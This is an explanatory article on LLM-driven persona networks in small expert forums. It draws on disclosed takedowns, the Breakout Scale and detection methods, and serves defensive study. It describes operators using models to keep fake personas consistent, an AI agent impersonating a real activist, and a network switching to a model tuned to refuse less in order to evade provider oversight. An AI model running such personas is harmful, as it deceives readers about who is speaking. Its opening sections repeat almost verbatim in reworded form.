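# Detecting persona networks run by language models in small expert online communities

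## What is a persona network, and why do small expert communities differ?

A persona network is a group of online accounts that seem to belong to different people but have one hidden operator. The operator may be a person, a company, a state body or an AI agent, which is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Each account is a sockpuppet, a false account whose owner hides their identity or their control of other accounts. Sockpuppets are much older than AI, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft some or all of the posts and give each account a life story and a voice.

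Researchers mostly find such networks in influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape what an audience believes while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, gives the example of a hundred accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and push one political view for a week. States run operations like this too. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes one, probably Chinese, whose operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Nearly all the documented cases are political and took place on very large platforms.

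A smaller, invented case shows the problem in an expert setting. Suppose a forum for database engineers has 500 active members, and six of them are personas written by one contractor, whom a vendor pays. Over two months, all six praise the vendor's product. One describes moving a payments system onto it, another complains about the documentation but likes the speed, and a third recommends it to a newcomer who asked for advice. The personas have different employers and temperaments. A reader who takes their posts for six independent recommendations has been misled by synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. The product may be excellent, and every technical statement in the posts may be true, but the contractor has still deceived readers about who is recommending the product and how many people are.

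### AI text, AI accounts and secret coordination

AI-written text, AI-run accounts, and secretly coordinated accounts can each occur without the other two, but people often confuse them.

People can post AI-generated text without using a false account. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators, a moderator of the history forum r/AskHistorians imagines an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. The moderator considers this a perfectly acceptable use of a tool, since the thinking is the expert's own. An AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, might well flag that answer, but the flag would not be evidence of deception.

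An automated account does not have to pretend to be human. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots, and most were useful or at least harmless. Reddit's AutoModerator, which applies rules that each community's moderators configure, has commented more than 600 million times since 2015. Some of the other bots were early language models that talked to one another in forums set up for them. The sample leans towards benign bots, because a bot needed at least ten user votes to be included and covert bots tend to vanish before they collect that many.

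Accounts can coordinate secretly without AI. *An Army of Me* (2017) studied sockpuppets in discussion communities, mainly pairs of accounts, years before language models could have written their posts. Real people with real accounts can also coordinate in secret, as when members of one community go to another to swing a poll. Accounts that are openly AI can also hide a common owner. On Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same post 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

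Accounts that nobody is directing can also behave alike and be mistaken for a persona network. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends and memes as examples of people converging independently. Six engineers might all praise a database in the same month because a good new version came out.

*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four questions about a campaign: whether its content lacks honest grounding in evidence, whether its actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone has disclosed what is going on. The invented network on the database forum has false actors, coordination and concealment. Its content need not be bad, so a fact-checker could read all six posts and find nothing wrong. The paper treats an anonymous account as misrepresentation only when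 it pretends to be somebody its owner is not, a distinction that matters on forums where nearly everybody uses a pseudonym.

### How a model keeps up a persona

A language model does not by itself retain earlier conversations, so the operator usually keeps a file for each persona to make it consistent. The file holds a short biography (job, opinions, manner of writing) and perhaps a record of what the account has already said. When a thread looks worth joining, the operator or a program gives the model the biography and the thread, and the model drafts a reply in character. Then a human reads the draft and posts it, or software posts it unread, and the new post goes into the record.

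Disclosed operations contain all of these parts, though not always together. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a marketing firm that had ChatGPT read social media posts about Philippine politics, propose themes for replies, and then write comments in bulk, typically of ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments. This covers the drafting half of the process, with hardly any persona. Anthropic describes the other half, in which operators increasingly keep their instructions in lasting memory files instead of retyping them. In one operation, this let a shared AI agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. The same agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style, and held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows were unaware of it.

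These cases are political, but someone could use the same procedure on an expert forum, in a thread about query planners for example.

### What sets small expert communities apart

A small expert community is a forum, mailing list, wiki, subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) or open-source project with tens to a few thousand active members who share specialist knowledge. *Why Do People Participate in Small Online Communities?* (Hwang and Foote, 2021) provides the closest look at life inside small communities, based on interviews with twenty Reddit users. They were recruited from ten subreddits, which had between about 5 and 240 people commenting in a month and covered topics including data archiving, a fibre-art technique and a breakfast food. These are hobbies more than professions, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so applying the findings below to professional communities, such as those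 of database engineers, requires some care.

The obvious difference is size. Six accounts are a negligible share of a platform with millions of users, but they are 1.2% of the active members on the engineers' forum. Their share of those who post may be far larger. If only thirty accounts post in a given month, the six are a fifth of them. Members also read their posts. Several of Hwang and Foote's interviewees said they at least skimmed every post. But a regular who skims everything will see all six recommendations, perhaps in the same week, and may start to wonder whether they are connected, while hardly anyone on a mass platform is in a position to notice the pattern.

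The interviews suggest that reputation does not protect a small group, even though members might be expected to know one another. Participants cared about the content and mostly ignored who had posted it; one said he did not "tend to pay attention to" usernames. Most members were strangers and stayed strangers, which makes it easier for one person to introduce several new identities. Other expert communities do track reputation, through points for good answers or the right to approve changes to code. There an operator must do months of useful work to build an account's reputation, or else fake it. *An Army of Me* suggests, as a guess for later research, that sockpuppets on question-and-answer sites may exist mainly to upvote their owner's answers. Because this kind of reputation is slow to earn, readers place more trust in accounts that have it.

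The moderators are volunteers. Hwang and Foote's interviewees seldom noticed them and often did not know the rules. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites earlier work showing that moderators often lack reliable automated tools and fall back on community rules of thumb and laborious review. Moderators can also do harm by overreacting. One interviewee, who ran a small subreddit overrun by spam bots, purged its posts, and almost nobody posted there again. But a moderator who knows the subject and the regulars can look closely at one odd account, which no platform can do for every user. Sun and colleagues think covert bots are arguably a less severe problem on Reddit than elsewhere because moderation is heavy and users watch and vote on one another.

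Members feel most protected by their specialist knowledge. They told Hwang and Foote that outsiders were easy to spot, and when a poster tried to scam one group, a member said that this person could never have been a "real" member. I would not put much weight on that confidence, because people know only about the outsiders they caught.

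## What is a persona network, and why do small expert communities differ?

A persona network is a group of online accounts that look like separate people but that one hidden operator controls. The operator may be a person, a company, a state body or an AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Each account is a sockpuppet, a false account whose owner hides their identity or their control of other accounts. Sockpuppets are much older than AI, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft some or all of the posts and give each account a life story and a voice.

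Researchers mostly encounter such networks in influence operations, coordinated efforts to shape what an audience believes while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, gives the example of a hundred accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and push one political view for a week. States also run such operations. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes one, probably Chinese, whose operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Most documented cases are political and took place on very large platforms.

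Suppose a forum for database engineers has 500 active members, and over two months six of them praise the same product. One describes moving a payments system onto it, another complains about the documentation but likes the speed, and a third recommends it to a newcomer who asked for advice. The six appear to have different employers and personalities, but one contractor, paid by the vendor, writes for all of them. A reader who counts six independent recommendations is seeing synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. The contractor is deceiving readers about who is writing and how many writers there are, even if the product is excellent and every technical statement in the posts is true.

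### AI text, AI accounts and secret coordination

AI-written text, AI-run accounts, and secretly coordinated accounts can each occur without the other two, though people often confuse them.

A person with a genuine account can post AI-generated text. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators, a moderator of the history forum r/AskHistorians imagines an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. The moderator considers this perfectly acceptable because the thinking is the expert's own. An AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, might well flag that answer, but the flag would not be evidence that the expert was deceiving anyone.

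An automated account doesn't have to pretend to be human. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots, most of them long-lived and benevolent. Reddit's own AutoModerator, which moderators can adapt to their community, has commented more than 600 million times since 2015. Some of the other bots were early language models that talked to one another in dedicated forums. The sample leans towards benign bots because it includes only those with at least ten user votes, and covert bots may disappear before they get that many.

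People can secretly coordinate accounts without AI. *An Army of Me* (2017) studied sockpuppets in discussion communities, mainly pairs of accounts, years before ChatGPT. Real people with real accounts can also coordinate in secret, as when members of one community visit another together to swing a poll. Accounts that are openly AI can hide a common owner as well. On Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same post 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

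Independent accounts can also be mistaken for a network, because accounts can behave alike with nobody directing them. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends and memes as examples of people converging independently. Six engineers might all praise a database in the same month because a good new version came out.

In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) distinguish four questions about any campaign: whether its content lacks honest grounding in evidence, whether its actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone has disclosed what is going on. The invented network on the database forum has false actors, coordination and concealment, but it does not need bad content, so a fact-checker could read all six posts and find nothing wrong. They also note that withholding a name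 is not in itself misrepresentation, which matters on forums where most people use a pseudonym. Misrepresentation begins when the anonymous account pretends to be somebody its owner is not.

### How a model keeps up a persona

A language model does not by itself retain earlier conversations, so the operator usually keeps each persona consistent with a separate file. The file holds a short biography (job, opinions, writing style) and perhaps a record of the account's earlier posts. When a thread looks worth joining, the operator or a program gives the model the biography and the thread, and the model drafts a reply in character. A human then reads the draft and posts it, or software posts it unread, and the new post goes into the record.

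Disclosed operations contain these parts, though not always together. The marketing firm in OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics, propose themes for replies, and then write comments in bulk, typically of ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them. This operation used the model for drafting, with hardly any persona. Anthropic describes the persona side of the process, where operators increasingly keep their instructions in lasting memory files instead of retyping them. In one operation, this let a shared AI agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. In the same operation, the model read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style, and held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows were unaware of the impersonation.

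Nothing in the procedure is peculiar to politics. On an expert forum the thread would be about query speeds instead of presidents.

### What sets small expert communities apart

A small expert community is a forum, mailing list, wiki, subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) or open-source project with tens to a few thousand active members who share specialist knowledge. For *Why Do People Participate in Small Online Communities?*, Hwang and Foote (2021) interviewed twenty Reddit users about their experiences in small groups. They recruited from ten subreddits with about 5 to 240 monthly contributors, on topics including data archiving, a fibre-art technique and a breakfast food. These topics are hobbies more than professions, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so applying the findings to database engineers today requires some care.

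Six accounts are a negligible share of a platform with millions of users, but on the engineers' forum they are 1.2% of the active members. Their share of the discussion may be far larger. If only thirty people post in a given month, the six are a fifth of the people posting. Their posts also get read. Several of Hwang and Foote's interviewees said they at least skimmed every post. But a regular who skims everything will see all six recommendations, perhaps in the same week, and may become suspicious. Hardly anyone on a mass platform is in a position to notice that pattern.

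The interviews suggest that reputation does not protect a small group, even though one would expect its members to know each other. Participants cared about the content and mostly ignored who had posted it, and most members remained strangers. This makes it easier for an operator to introduce several new identities. Other expert communities do track reputation, through points for good answers or the right to approve changes to code. An operator there must do months of useful work before an account carries weight, or else fake its reputation. *An Army of Me* raises the possibility that sockpuppets on question-and-answer sites serve mainly to upvote their owner's answers. Because reputation in these communities is slow to earn, readers place more trust in an account that has it.

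Moderators in these communities are usually volunteers. Hwang and Foote's interviewees seldom noticed the moderators and often did not know the rules. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites earlier work showing that moderators often lack reliable automated tools and rely instead on community rules of thumb and laborious review. Overreacting can also do harm. One interviewee, who ran a small subreddit overrun by spam bots, purged its posts, and afterwards hardly anybody posted there. But a moderator who knows the subject and the regulars can look closely at one odd account, which a platform cannot do for every user. Sun and colleagues think covert bots are arguably a less severe problem on Reddit than elsewhere because Reddit is heavily moderated and its users watch and vote on one another.

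Members of small expert communities feel most protected by their specialist knowledge. They told Hwang and Foote that outsiders were easy to spot, and when a poster tried to scam one group, a member insisted that the poster could not have been a "real" member. This confidence is weak evidence, because members know only about the outsiders they caught. Members also assumed that others in the group knew what they were talking about, so a newcomer who sounds competent gets trust that a larger forum would withhold. In 2021, sounding competent about an obscure subject mostly required being competent. A language model can now supply the vocabulary, though an expert who asks an awkward follow-up question may still expose an account with no experience of the product.

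Finally, readers of expert forums act on what they read. An engineer may choose a database that an employer then runs for years, or a maintainer may accept code that thousands of programs depend on. Persuading one such reader can be worth more than a million views, which explains why an operator might target a community of 500 people, though this is an inference from what such communities are for and not a measured result. The stakes also make readers careful. Somebody about to commit a company's money will probably test the product and ask colleagues first, so six forum posts may have little influence on the decision.

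### False positive rate, base rate and precision

Judging a test for false accounts requires three terms. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the test wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of accounts in the community that are false. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are false.

High precision is easy to mistake for a low false positive rate. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a search for coordinated false accounts on a platform for AI agents. Its method flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts, and a manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94% of them as false, which is a precision of 94%. If those 200 were typical, about 6,900 of the flagged accounts were genuine. The platform had at most about 66,000 genuine accounts in total, so the false positive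 rate was at least 10%. Precision was high because most accounts on the platform were false, and the same method would be less precise in a community where most accounts are genuine.

On the database forum, where 6 of the 500 accounts are sockpuppets, a test with that 10% false positive rate would flag about 49 of the 494 genuine engineers. Even if it also caught all six sockpuppets, they would make up only 6 of about 55 flagged accounts, a precision of about 11%.

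### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly rate how far an operation has spread using the Breakout Scale, a six-category system by Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) describes the scale as measuring how many platforms the content is on and how many communities it moves through. Nimmo explains the categories, with examples of each, in a chapter for the collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

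| Category | What puts an operation there | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost one another while other users ignore them |
| Two | Several platforms but no spread beyond the original community, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
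| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in several countries picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | The British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
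| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation ran |

A "community" here is a self-defined group of like-minded people who get their content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readership. An expert forum plainly qualifies. So the six accounts on the database forum are a Category One operation, the lowest there is, and they would remain one if they talked half the members into switching products. (Category Six does cover real-world effects, but Nimmo's cases are riots and diplomatic incidents, and a purchasing decision would be a stretch.)

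This is consistent with Nimmo's description of the scale. He says it measures potential impact, from evidence that investigators can see while an operation is still running, and that measuring actual impact would take much larger data sets and later analysis. A low category therefore doesn't mean that an operation is harmless. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and fits poorly where wide exposure is not the aim. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 call for new frameworks centred on "relationship building and community integration", which describes a network that works slowly on an expert forum rather well.

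### The questions at issue

Whether such networks seriously threaten small expert communities depends on four things, and people often present evidence about one as evidence about another.

In *TeleTwin*, a study of channels on the messaging service Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) put the cost of producing fluent political text in a consistent persona at nearly zero. An operator also needs accounts, time and some standing in the group, and these may not have become easier to get at the same rate.

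The detectability of persona networks is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the false accounts on a real platform to check a test against. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted their own campaigns in real Telegram data, detectors that look for identical text failed once the messages varied in wording. Their experiment doesn't show whether an expert forum, with less data but more attentive readers, would do better.

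Reach means whether genuine people see the posts. Most of the content Anthropic traced in its influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement, but those operations were competing for attention on crowded platforms. In a forum whose members skim every thread, genuine people will see an operator's posts.

That leaves effect: whether any engineer who reads the six posts chooses a different database because of them.

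## What have disclosed takedowns found?

Most of the public evidence about persona networks comes from takedowns, in which a platform or AI provider removes an operation's accounts and often reports what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish such reports, and university researchers occasionally describe a network that is still running. Almost all the cases below come from large platforms and news sites.

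### Networks of false accounts

The largest operation that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 had, by its operators' own count, hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts. OpenAI learned about it from a single ChatGPT user, whom its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments from false accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked for help with the wording of a status report on the same campaign, so the operators had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

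According to the user's other status reports, the "cyber special operations" involved 300 operators in the user's province alone, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, and trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm much of this, and people who report to superiors have reason to exaggerate. The engagement figures are easier to believe because they are unflattering. One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

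The Takaichi posts that OpenAI could find did even worse. The campaign's most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views, and a set of YouTube videos had at most four views each. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI saw only what was left.

The operators had aims besides persuasion. According to the user, they posted abuse under one dissident's posts on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted his account, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. Small communities might be especially vulnerable to this tactic, because losing the one member who answers most of the hard questions harms a forum even if no reader changes their mind.

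In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of users, both probably in China, who tried to influence American arguments about AI and technology. The group behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted this material alongside links to real news stories on the subject. The group also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

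One internal report that they gave ChatGPT to edit described a slower plan for Facebook. The plan was to create believable, long-lasting personas with everyday lives, which would support one another's posts while appearing unconnected. This resembles the invented network on the database forum much more than the comments on X did.

In the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", the prompts contained terms typical of people in China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The users wanted comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and the cartoons were to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked their accounts to a group of X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, a claim OpenAI calls entirely false. OpenAI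 didn't give the total number of accounts for either campaign. It found no meaningful spread and rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

Linvill and Warren (2024), of Clemson University, provide a better count for an older network in *Digital Yard Signs*. They found at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times that year while posing as conservative Americans. A language model wrote replies to real users' posts about the presidential race, six congressional races and two policy issues. The accounts also posted about sport, probably as camouflage. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. The average account had 24 followers, most of them apparently fake.

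Posts with low engagement can still reach many people. The accounts posted only in other people's threads, where a typical reply got several dozen views. At thirty views each, 130,000 replies would add up to almost four million views for a network with hardly any real followers. It is unclear whether those views had any effect. Linvill and Warren note that the network took sides in two Republican primaries, with over 1,200 posts in one and over 2,800 in the other, and the candidate it backed lost each time.

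Of these operations, the Clemson network most resembled a forum network, because its posts reached readers through the threads they appeared in rather than through the accounts' followers. But its accounts never answered replies. On an expert forum, where people ask follow-up questions, a member who kept recommending a database but never answered questions about it would soon look odd.

Some operators do try to hold conversations. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers networks removed in the last quarter of 2025, describes an Iranian operation aimed at the United States. Its Instagram personas both amplified content and tried to build relationships. Meta also removed a Pakistani operation aimed at Pakistanis. It used AI to help produce content in several languages and promoted its websites through pages and personas, some of which used stolen photographs. In 2025, Anthropic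 described a commercial service that used Claude to run about 100 personas, so operators can also rent out this capability.

### False experts and false journalists

Other operators put their effort into one convincing institution or a few convincing authors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website listed scholars including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. For example, a paper on migration governance was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

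ChatGPT wrote none of those articles. Operators in Russia used it to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and to reply to real Substack users. Most posts got few views, but about a dozen Telegram channels connected to the operators generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

Unusually, journalists and researchers could check parts of this story themselves. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known the site was using her name, and found that two other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that UNICEF denied partnering with the institute, whose site still claimed the partnership. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found traces of real people in Israel who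 may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

The Burke Institute was a false expert community, so its operators did not have to convince the members of a real one. One of its articles called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", evidently a machine translation of the Russian for "traffic light". A general reader might miss the mistake, but anyone who follows German politics would notice it. The contractor on the database forum has the harder task of convincing database engineers about databases.

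In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two further cases. The first, "Dark Clark", is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre that claimed to study Latin America's relations with India. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives appeared to control the centre and recruited real people in Latin America to work for it. These employees did original research in good faith and apparently did not know who employed them. The operatives used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, adds that they used it for translation, editing and reports to their superiors.

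Some of the forgeries spread widely. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording released during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

The second October case, "Bogus Bylines", was an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize, though one had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

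Johnson reports that OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" five out of six and "Bogus Bylines" four. OpenAI had already placed two operations at the low end of Category Four in February, although Johnson calls Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines the first high-impact campaigns it has disclosed. In one of the February operations, "No Bell", African news sites published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no trace of him in Norway's research database. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. In the other, "Trolling Stone", several regional outlets in Argentina ran articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader whom the Argentine authorities had arrested.

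| Case and date of disclosure | Likely operator | Main use of AI | Known size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson network, September 2024 | Unknown, possibly American | Replies to real users | At least 686 accounts | Several dozen views for a typical post |
| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | Chinese law enforcement | Status reports in ChatGPT; trials of local open-weight models | Thousands of accounts, by the operators' count | Little for most posts; no rating |
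| "Trolling Stone", February 2026 | Users in several countries, including a for-hire operator in Pakistan | Articles and comments | Six Facebook pages and an unknown number of accounts | Low Category Four |
| "No Bell", February 2026 | A user probably in Russia | Articles and social media posts | One invented scholar and several Facebook pages | Low Category Four |
| "Fish Food", February 2026 | Users linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Posts and batches of comments | No total given | High Category Three |
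| "Data Center Bandwagon", June 2026 | A Chinese company with government clients | Comments, images and code | No total given | Category One |
| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | Users probably serving Chinese state interests | Comments and cartoons | No total given | Category One |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Users in Russia | Posts promoting a website | One false institute and about a dozen Telegram channels | Low Category Three |
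| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | A Russian group | Forged documents, audio scripts and translation | One false research centre with real staff | Category Five |
| "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | An Iranian group, possibly commercial | Article editing, pitches and comments | Seven invented journalists | Category Four |

### Why articles seemed to travel further than posts

Operators who placed material in news outlets got higher ratings than those who relied on false accounts, probably because an outlet already has readers, while a new account on X has none. Six tweets from "Fish Food" illustrate how much an existing audience matters. OpenAI found that a user had generated all six from one prompt and that six different accounts had posted them. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827.

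OpenAI concludes that follower count mattered more than the use of a machine to write the text. The comparison covers only six tweets, and followers don't explain the whole gap in views, since the bigger account had about 730 times the followers but about 2,600 times the views. But wording is unlikely to explain the gap, because one prompt produced all six tweets.

A false journalist also has to convince only one editor to reach an audience. The outlet then publishes the article under its own name, and other outlets may republish it. Seven invented journalists could therefore get almost 100 articles into circulation, while the same group's social media comments went mostly unnoticed. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) had already described users, probably in China, whose AI-written Spanish articles appeared on Latin American news sites.

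However, the ratings exaggerate the difference. A four means that an editor accepted an article, whether or not anybody read it. Typical Facebook posts from "Trolling Stone" drew fewer than ten reactions, but the operation got a four because of its placements. Johnson reports that the Iranian group's articles also often drew few comments or reactions. None of these reports gives readership figures for the planted articles.

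The five for "Dark Clark" is also hard to interpret. Fact-checks and official denials are good evidence that a claim reached people in authority and that they thought it worth answering, but weaker evidence that the public believed it. Paid human researchers also produced much of the centre's output, so its success is little evidence of what a language model can do by itself. In a passage that Antoniuk quotes, OpenAI said that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

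False accounts on X drew little engagement mostly because they lacked followers. A new account doesn't need followers on a small forum where members skim every thread, so the low engagement on X is less reassuring for such a forum than it seems. No disclosed case shows how a false account would fare on one.

### How investigators find an operation

Unlike forum moderators, AI providers can read an operator's instructions. Operators often use the same chatbot for administrative work and propaganda. According to Johnson, the users behind "Dark Clark" discussed wages, hiring and firing in their chats, and OpenAI inferred from this that they ran the research centre rather than merely worked for it. In "Trolling Stone", a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions requiring each fake account to post twenty times a day.

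To connect the chat records to public accounts, investigators next search the web for exact copies of text the model generated, which is how OpenAI matched the six tweets in "Fish Food". OpenAI couldn't do this for the Takaichi campaign because ChatGPT hadn't written the posts. But the user's status report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which was rare enough to search for. OpenAI found a few memes with it on several sites, posted by accounts that mostly dated from late October, as the status report had implied.

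For "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI relied on how the accounts interacted. The accounts that complained of compromised ChatGPT data repeatedly amplified the accounts posting the campaign's material, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every account that quoted that post seemed inauthentic. Most of the evidence for a connection was therefore circumstantial, but X had suspended the accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment.

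Social media platforms start with how accounts behave. Meta, for example, says it acts on deception and coordination regardless of content. Some of the evidence that exposes a network is public. Facebook shows where a page's managers are, so OpenAI could see that pages posing as Argentine news outlets had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A page about Kenyan affairs, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5".

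Companies also pass leads to one another. The "No Bell" investigation began with a tip from Meta, and so did the one described in OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025), about a Chinese network that posted on both sides of divisive American issues. The Burke Institute inquiry began with AI-generated posts on social media, which led OpenAI to the website. OpenAI does not explain what first drew its attention to many of the other cases, including both June campaigns.

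In the Clemson case, the operator's carelessness helped Linvill and Warren work out which models the network ran on and some of the instructions the models had received. One account told a US senator that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". Others posted the model's notes to its user, with remarks about which instructions it had followed.

These methods would probably not expose the six personas on the database forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a grey zone, where a prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. A request for a friendly paragraph about a database's speed falls into that zone, since honest marketing staff often make such requests. To recognise the abuse, the provider would need to know where the paragraphs are posted, and an independent forum has no company like Meta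 behind it to tip the provider off.

### What the disclosures leave out

Takedown reports cover only the operations that someone caught. The operators who pasted their employers' paperwork into ChatGPT, or whose accounts posted the model's own notes, were easy to catch, and more careful operators may be missing from the reports. The low reach of the known operations might mean that persona networks rarely work, or that investigators tend to find the careless ones.

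Successful operations can also attract attention, so disclosed cases are not biased only toward failures. "Dark Clark" prompted fact-checks because its stories spread. But success offsets the bias only if journalists and officials notice it, and they would have no reason to notice six supposed engineers agreeing about a database in an expert forum.

For the same reason, the rising scores do not establish a trend. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that no operation in OpenAI's 2024 report scored above two, and by October 2026 OpenAI was reporting a five. Operators may have improved, but OpenAI may also have become better at tracing planted articles or chosen more striking cases to publish.

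Each provider sees only how its own models are used. The "No Bell" user also worked with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, previously exposed by OpenAI, that was making videos with other companies' tools. The Takaichi campaign went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to plan it.

Open-weight models leave a bigger gap in provider reports, because an operator who runs one privately leaves no records with any provider. The Clemson network began on OpenAI's models and in June 2024 switched to Dolphin, an openly released model tuned to refuse less. Linvill and Warren could follow the switch only because Dolphin's notes kept appearing in the posts. The Chinese police teams also appear to have relied on locally run models. It is odd, then, that the operators in June used ChatGPT to attack American AI, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why they did.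 Provider reports therefore mostly cover operators who did not run their models privately.

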